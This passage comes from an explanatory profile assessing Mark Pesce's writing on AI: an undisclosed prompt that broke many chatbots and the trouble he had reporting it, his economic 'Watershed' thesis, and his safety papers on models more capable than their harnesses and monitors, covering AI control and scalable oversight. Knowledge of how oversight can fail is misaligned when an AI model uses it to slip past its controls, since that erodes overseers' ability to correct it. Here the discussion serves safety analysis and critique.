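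Pesce had found an ordinary prompt that could make many models fail, which is worrying whatever the cause. He concluded that the flaw lay in the transformer, the design that underlies almost all large language models, but his test does not establish that. Claude is also a transformer, and it did not fail. Models from different companies also have other things in common, including much of their training text. The result also exposes a weakness in his advice to compare several models, since most of them failed on the same prompt.

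A friend in Sydney told him that he had to report the fault properly, and he spent most of a week trying. Contacts at Microsoft asked him to file a vulnerability report. When he did, he noticed that Copilot was missing from the form's list of Microsoft products. A day later the security team replied that he had found a bug but not a vulnerability. Groq, a company that runs other firms' models on its own chips, answered the next day that it had reproduced the problem in all the models it offered and would tell their makers.

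Other companies were harder to reach. Mistral did not answer two messages sent through its contact page. Pesce could reach a start-up worth about a billion dollars only through its public relations agency, which passed the report to the chief technology officer, who never replied. He knew a vice-president at another company, worth trillions, and after a week was told that its AI team was too busy dealing with problems in a model it had just released.

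Pesce told the story in a column for The Register, *I stumbled upon LLM Kryptonite*, but did not reveal the prompt. He summed up the experience to Heavybit by saying "there is no reporting process, full stop."

That claim is too strong, because Microsoft had a form and a team that replied within a day, and Groq dealt with the report well. But Microsoft's process was for security holes and had no obvious place for reporting a chatbot that simply broke. The start-up and Mistral seem to have had no working process. Microsoft's distinction between a bug and a vulnerability is reasonable if the prompt spoils only the sender's own conversation. Pesce thought the prompt could do more. He said he had accidentally used it to "DDOS GPT-4", that is, to overload the service so that other people could not use it, but he gave no details.

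Without the prompt, outsiders can't tell how serious the fault was, whether anyone fixed it, or whether Pesce was right about the cause. Groq's confirmation is the best evidence that the fault existed, although we know of it through Pesce. He had a good reason to withhold the prompt, since others might have used it to cause harm. Security researchers usually deal with this risk by reporting a flaw privately and publishing it once the maker has had time to fix it, but this works only if the maker responds.

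Other researchers reached a similar conclusion after a much larger test. At the hacker conference DEF CON, nearly 500 people tried to break AI models, and even newcomers succeeded. Slashdot's *Hackers Call Current AI Security Testing 'Bullshit'*, from February 2025, reports that the researchers wanted a system like Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, which the software industry has used since 1999 to record known security flaws. Sven Cattell, who leads the conference's AI Village, raised a problem that Pesce had not mentioned. Companies do not clearly document what their models are supposed to do, so it can be hard to say what counts as a fault. One Slashdot reader doubted that the older system could work for AI, because AI does not behave like ordinary software.

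### What he expected from the technology

Despite his interest in chatbots, Pesce did not think in 2024 that they were on the way to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can match people at every kind of intellectual work. He told Chalmers that no current research showed a path from the transformer to AGI. He also called AGI a "pernicious myth", because people have never agreed on what intelligence is. He said early AI researchers had used chess as the measure because they could all play it. His complaint about the word is fair, but machines can become far more capable without anyone agreeing on what to call it.

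He also described language models as very sophisticated search engines that work on 30 years of material people have put online. This is misleading because a language model composes new text from patterns it learned in training, whereas a search engine finds pages that people wrote. The model can therefore write a function to Pesce's specification even when no page contains it, but it can also invent facts.

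He predicted that by 2026 or 2027 people would call the AI of 2024 "automations" and be completely comfortable with it. That name has not caught on so far. He said AGI would have to beat people so thoroughly, on every conceivable measure, that nobody could deny it. He saw no sign of that, and admitted that even this standard was a "vibe" rather than a test.

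## What does he argue about AI in 2026, and how well does it hold up?

Two years after describing language models as very sophisticated search engines, Pesce argued that they had made thinking so cheap that every business would have to change. He made the case in *Foundations of Post-Watershed Economics* (April 2026), the first in a series of papers on his site, The Watershed.

### Why cheap thinking would change business

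The argument relies on three terms. A token is the small unit of text, often part of a word, that a language model reads or produces. AI companies charge by the token, so Pesce also uses the word for a unit of purchased thinking. Agents, which his manual for beginners had covered, are models that work through long tasks mostly on their own. Pesce uses "harness" for anything that directs a model's output toward a result, including Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, a well-written prompt, or a company's way of working. In *𝜶 and Harnesses* (2026), he cites an experiment by Lee and colleagues at Stanford, who found that changing the harness around the same model could change its test score by a factor of up to six.

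Pesce's argument starts with the period between mid-November and early December 2025, when Google, Anthropic and OpenAI released Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. He says agents could work alone for only minutes before these releases, but for hours, sometimes days, afterwards. He calls this the Watershed, and defines it as the moment when giving a task to AI reliably earns more than it costs, counting the tokens, the harness and the time people spend checking the result.

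The cost of thinking then falls towards zero, and businesses use far more of it, just as total coal consumption rose in the nineteenth century when engines became more efficient. But if everyone can buy the same thinking cheaply, nobody can earn unusual profits by thinking better. Profit has to come from things tokens cannot buy, such as land, licences, existing customers and trust. A mining company can spend tokens to find ore, and its mineral rights still protect it from competitors. A consultancy that sells only expensive thinking has no such protection, because its clients can run the agents themselves. Pesce expects the owners of chip factories, data centres and power supplies to gain most, since a new chip factory takes three to four years to reach full capacity.

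Pesce insists that the Watershed was a single event, not a gradual change, but he gives no measurements from before and after it. METR, a research group that tests AI on software tasks, reported in March 2025 that the length of the tasks AI could complete, measured by how long they take a person, had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. Steady growth could still make agents suddenly more useful, because an agent that can almost finish a job is much less useful than one that can finish it. But that would happen at different times for different jobs.

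Programmers also disagree about whether the agents' work is good enough. Armin Ronacher agrees with Pesce that agents now work alone for longer, but in June 2026 he complained that agents left alone for half an hour or more were writing worse code than programmers had produced with AI the previous autumn, when people stepped in more often.

The claim that thinking costs almost nothing is too strong. In *Ways to think about token pricing* (July 2026), the analyst Benedict Evans cites reports that AI companies have gross margins of 40 to 50 per cent on running their models. So 50 to 60 per cent of what customers pay goes on running costs, and training the next model costs far more again. Pesce himself points out in *How Much Does a Token Cost?* (2026) that paying a lawyer to check an AI-drafted contract costs far more than the tokens that produced it. Work that people must check will not be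 nearly free, however cheap tokens become.

### A cheaper way to sign documents

One of Pesce's examples of a business in danger is a document-signing service that charges $450 per team when a competitor charges $19 per organisation. In a note he identifies the services as DocuSign, which charges $15 to $45 per user per month, and Holosign. Because DocuSign charges per user, the difference in price depends on the size of the team and its plan. Ten people on the $45 plan would pay $450 a month, which is probably where his figure comes from. On the $15 plan they would pay $150, or about eight times Holosign's price instead of 24 times. A person working alone on that plan would pay $15, less than Holosign charges. These comparisons assume that Holosign's price is also monthly, which Pesce does not say.

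The saving would still be large for a big organisation. But he offers no evidence that customers have switched, and his own theory suggests a reason they might not. A signing service sells trust as well as software, because people need the other party to a contract to accept the signature, and he lists trust among the things tokens cannot buy.

### Have businesses lost value yet?

Pesce predicts that businesses built on expensive thinking will lose their value gradually and then suddenly. He declines to say when and says it could take "two years or ten", so the forecast cannot be proved wrong soon.

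Demand for AI has grown quickly, as he expected. In *Foundations* he cites the memory maker Micron, whose quarterly revenue rose from $8.05 billion to $23.86 billion in a year. In March 2026 NOOPS, the newsletter he runs with the web developer John Allsopp, put Anthropic's annualised revenue at $19 billion, after very rapid growth.

Anthropic's growth counts against another of Pesce's forecasts. In *Gresham's Law and the Fungibility of Tokens* (2026), he argued that cheap, "good enough" models would take most of the market and leave the leading labs with a shrinking luxury trade. The leading labs' trade is not shrinking, although they sell cheaper models too, which complicates the comparison. By NOOPS's own figures, openly available models accounted for only 12.3 per cent of the tokens on OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, in March.

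Other businesses show less sign of upheaval. Pesce cites a survey of about 6,000 executives, published in February 2026, in which 69 per cent of firms used AI but more than 80 per cent saw no effect on productivity. He also cites Deloitte, which found that only a quarter of companies had put 40 per cent or more of their AI experiments into regular use. Both surveys came out within about three months of the Watershed, so they provide little evidence about what followed. But in July, Evans still found it unclear how much of the recent surge in AI use was bringing benefits.

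Pesce attributes weak results from AI to firms adding it to old ways of working when they should be redesigning the work. This is plausible, but weak results then support his theory as much as strong ones would. His prediction that small firms built around AI will outperform older ones by a growing margin would be a better test, but he gives no figures for such firms.

### Models too capable for their controls

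Pesce's economic argument depends on harnesses being able to direct the models inside them. In *A Measure of Safety* (2026), he argues that a model much more capable than its harness may act in ways the harness can neither detect nor prevent. He therefore wants competing labs to test each new model before release, because they have a strong incentive to find its faults. He would allow the release only if they broadly agreed that the model was safe enough. He also asks the industry to accept that some models may never be safe to use, however profitable they might be.

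Rivals would look hard for faults, but they would also profit from delaying a competitor's product, so a rule that required their agreement would give them something close to a veto. OpenAI and Anthropic tried a milder version in 2025, testing each other's models, but those models were already public.

Pesce is less convincing about alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He says it does "almost nothing" about models that are more capable than their overseers, but researchers have worked on this problem for years under the name scalable oversight. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues that Pesce cites in his July papers, lists scalable oversight among five research problems, though it mainly discusses how to supervise a system when checking everything is impractical. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed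 having two AI systems debate in front of a human judge, who may recognise a flaw that one system points out even if they couldn't find it alone.

In 2023, OpenAI researchers tested the problem by training GPT-4 on answers from a much weaker model, about as capable as GPT-2. The weaker model stood in for people supervising a machine more capable than they are. With the best method, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks, well above its supervisor but below its own full ability.

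Pesce also calls for research into "harness defence", meaning harnesses that can resist a superior model. Since at least 2023, researchers in a field called AI control have been designing safeguards on the assumption that the model is trying to defeat them. He is right that nobody has solved the problem, but wrong to suggest that researchers have overlooked it.

### Three kinds of superintelligence

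In *Relative Superintelligence*, published in June 2026, Pesce says that people use "superintelligence" for three different things. One of these, projected superintelligence, exists only in the user's mind. His example is ELIZA, a 1966 program that imitated a therapist by matching patterns in what people typed. Some users felt it understood them. He says the danger is misplaced trust, which he had already warned businesses about, and the cure is to learn what the machine actually does.

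Pesce distinguishes relative superintelligence, which surpasses people in only one domain, from actual superintelligence, which would surpass them at everything. He thinks the relative kind has arrived, and points to a model that scored 97.6 per cent on the 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad. He says actual superintelligence does not exist yet, and that people may never have the tools to recognise it.

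Separating them is useful because teaching people how chatbots work would solve the first problem but wouldn't help with the other two. However, Pesce defines the middle term in two ways. In April he used it for a model that outmatches its harness, and in June for one that outperforms people in a domain. A mediocre model in a badly built harness could meet the first definition without surpassing any human expert. A pocket calculator meets the second, but it isn't a concern because anyone can check its sums.

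The paper centres on whether people can check a model's work. Pesce borrows the programmer Steve Yegge's idea of a "discernment horizon", the hardest answer a person can judge. Beyond it, a user cannot tell whether the model is right, or as Yegge puts it, "Superhuman means unverifiable." Pesce concludes that businesses should choose the most capable model whose work they can still check, even if a more capable one is available.

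He says that three independent lines of argument lead to this conclusion. Two come from his own April papers on safety and token costs, and the second paper uses categories from the first, so only Yegge's argument could count as independent.

### Can anyone check superhuman work?

In mathematics, a simple program can check a proof written by something cleverer than itself. Pesce explained why a month later in *Defending the Loop* (2026), without mentioning the slogan he had just adopted. Finding a proof may take extraordinary ability, but checking one means confirming that each step follows from the last by fixed rules, which a proof checker of a few thousand lines can do.

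His example is a question that the mathematician Paul Erdős asked in 1946. Given a number of points on a flat surface, how many pairs can be exactly the same distance apart? Erdős conjectured a limit only slightly above the number of points, and mathematicians widely believed him for 80 years. In 2026 an OpenAI system found arrangements that exceed the limit. A coding agent, with some human help, translated the disproof into Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check, and the checker accepted it. Pesce adds that AI systems now need relatively few attempts to prove competition theorems that automated provers could not prove at all a few years earlier.

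The Erdős result refutes the slogan as a general rule. It also undermines Pesce's claim in June that only a greater superintelligence could check a superintelligence. Checking still has a limit, as he says himself, because a checker can confirm that work meets its specification but not that the specification is right. For example, the Ariane 5 rocket broke up on its first flight in 1996 because its software, which did what its designers had specified for the slower Ariane 4, tried to fit a number into a space too small for it. Engineers had deliberately left that conversion unprotected because the number could never have grown so large on Ariane 4.

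Most work has no proof checker. Nobody can prove that a marketing plan is good, and even laboratory results need interpreting. Pesce gives the example of the A-Lab, an automated laboratory whose team reported 41 new materials in 17 days in 2023. The robots had worked, but human crystallographers had to recheck the software's interpretation of the results. After a formal correction, most of the findings stood, several were inconclusive, and "new" meant only new to the laboratory's own prediction software. Experts could still catch those mistakes. Yegge and Pesce have a stronger case when no expert can evaluate a result and no proof is possible.

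### Has progress flattened for most users?

In the same June paper, Pesce says the intelligence curve has already flattened for most users and organisations, though it is still rising in the labs. He gives two reasons: governments will restrict the best models, and people cannot notice improvements they are unable to judge.

The first reason looked strong at the time. That month the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable 5, and in *Turing Police* (2026) Pesce predicted that AI would be divided into unregulated, regulated and restricted tiers. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), by late June OpenAI's GPT-5.6 also appeared to be available only to a small set of US companies, at the government's request.

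Still, Pesce credits Fable 5 with helping him write *Defending the Loop*, which is dated July, so the restriction does not seem to have shut him out. Models that anyone could download had also been improving. In the NOOPS (2026) issue for the week of 20 April, he and Allsopp reported that a new Qwen model with 27 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned) beat an older one with 397 billion on every major coding test. A smaller model can run on much cheaper equipment, so users without access to the best models were still gaining two months before he said the curve had flattened for them.

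His second reason is harder to test. A company whose problems are already easy for AI would gain nothing from a better model, but neither would a company that had barely adopted AI, so both would look the same in surveys of business results.

### Insurance as a regulator

Pesce thinks insurers could control AI faster than governments can. He begins *Delayed Neutrons* (July 2026) with nuclear reactors. Most neutrons fly off the instant an atom splits, and a reaction that ran on these alone would change too fast for anyone to control. Fewer than one per cent arrive seconds later. Operators run the reactor so that it depends on these delayed neutrons, which slows its changes to a manageable pace.

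Using AI to build better AI also involves delays, including months of training and the points where a person must approve a change. Competition encourages companies to remove these delays. Pesce argues that parliaments take years to respond, but an insurer can change its prices quickly and loses money if it sets them too low. The insurer would ask whether a customer's records of checks are reliable, how many other customers use the same model and would fail at the same time, how fast the system changes, and who can stop it. Customers who kept human approval would pay less. His precedent is Lloyd's Register, which graded the soundness of ships from the 1760s. Owners of badly graded ships paid ruinous premiums, so the grades influenced shipping long before governments did.

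Many insurers have so far chosen to exclude AI from their policies, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS. It cites a 2025 assessment by the Geneva Association, an insurance research body, in which generative AI failed three of the industry's nine tests of insurability and struggled with five more. The main obstacle is that insurers cannot see which models their customers run or whether the promised safeguards exist. Pesce's records are meant to solve this problem, but in *The Principles of Loop Governance* (2026) he concedes that no signature can prove a record is complete.

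Some start-ups do sell AI insurance, according to Cristian Trout, who works for one of them. But insurance may not prevent harm, since insured companies may take more risks. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that the effect depends on conditions such as whether a company could pay for the damage it causes. Pesce accepts that governments would have to cover catastrophic losses and that insurance would not apply to states, which bear their own risks. He also admits that insurers have almost no history of AI losses to base prices on. This is a serious weakness because the plan depends on accurate prices.

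### How Pesce produces the work

The papers carry the heading "University of Sydney", where Pesce has his honorary appointment, but he publishes them himself. He credits Claude Cowork, an Anthropic tool, with drafting four of the 2026 papers, including *A Measure of Safety* and *Relative Superintelligence*, from his notes. He takes responsibility for any errors.

Pesce used a stricter process for four papers in July. Claude drafted them, Pesce directed and edited, and a separate reviewer compared the claims with their sources. Pesce does not say who or what the reviewer was. *The Verification Record* (2026) lists the 75 faults found this way. The reviewer found no invented sources, but found exaggerated claims, predictions restated as fact, and a "Stein's inequality" that does not exist. Publishing the list is unusually candid, and *Verification Design* (2026) invites outsiders to add to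 it. The list also gives readers a reason to be careful with *Foundations*, which never went through the process.

NOOPS has no comparable list of mistakes. Allsopp and Pesce publish its weekly essays for free and keep most of the daily notes for subscribers. The most expensive tier costs $199 a month and includes quarterly dinners. They also base investment views on the papers. In the NOOPS issue for the week of 20 April, they recommended "Long harness-defence" days after Pesce published the paper calling for it.

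On the newsletter's front page they grade six "selected calls", marking four as confirmed, two as still in progress and none as wrong. Readers cannot work out how often they are right without seeing the calls they left out. One of the confirmed calls is also hard to reconcile with Pesce's later work. In January 2025 they said that the low cost of training a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek had shown that the "compute moat", the protection a company gets from owning a great deal of computing power, was an illusion. They count the fall in the chipmaker NVIDIA's share price weeks later as confirmation. Fifteen months after that call, Pesce argued in *Foundations* that lasting value would be found in computing infrastructure.
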